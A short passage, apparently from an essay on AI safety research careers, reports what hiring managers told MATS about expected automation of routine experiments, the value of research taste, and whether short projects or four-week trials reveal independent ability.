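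The hiring managers MATS interviewed expect AI to take over more of the routine work of running experiments, and they expect to need fewer junior people for it within two to five years. They put more value on research taste and the ability to check a model's output. If they are right, a tidy paper with standard experiments will impress them less than it once did. The researcher with the Turkish probe would do better to explain why the question was worth asking and how the controls ruled out bad translations, which is possible in either a paper or a blog post.

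Some of those managers told MATS that a three-month project can be too short to distinguish someone who can work independently from someone who only does well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. An independent researcher with a job may find it harder to arrange a month-long trial than to spend a hundred or so hours writing a paper in the evenings.
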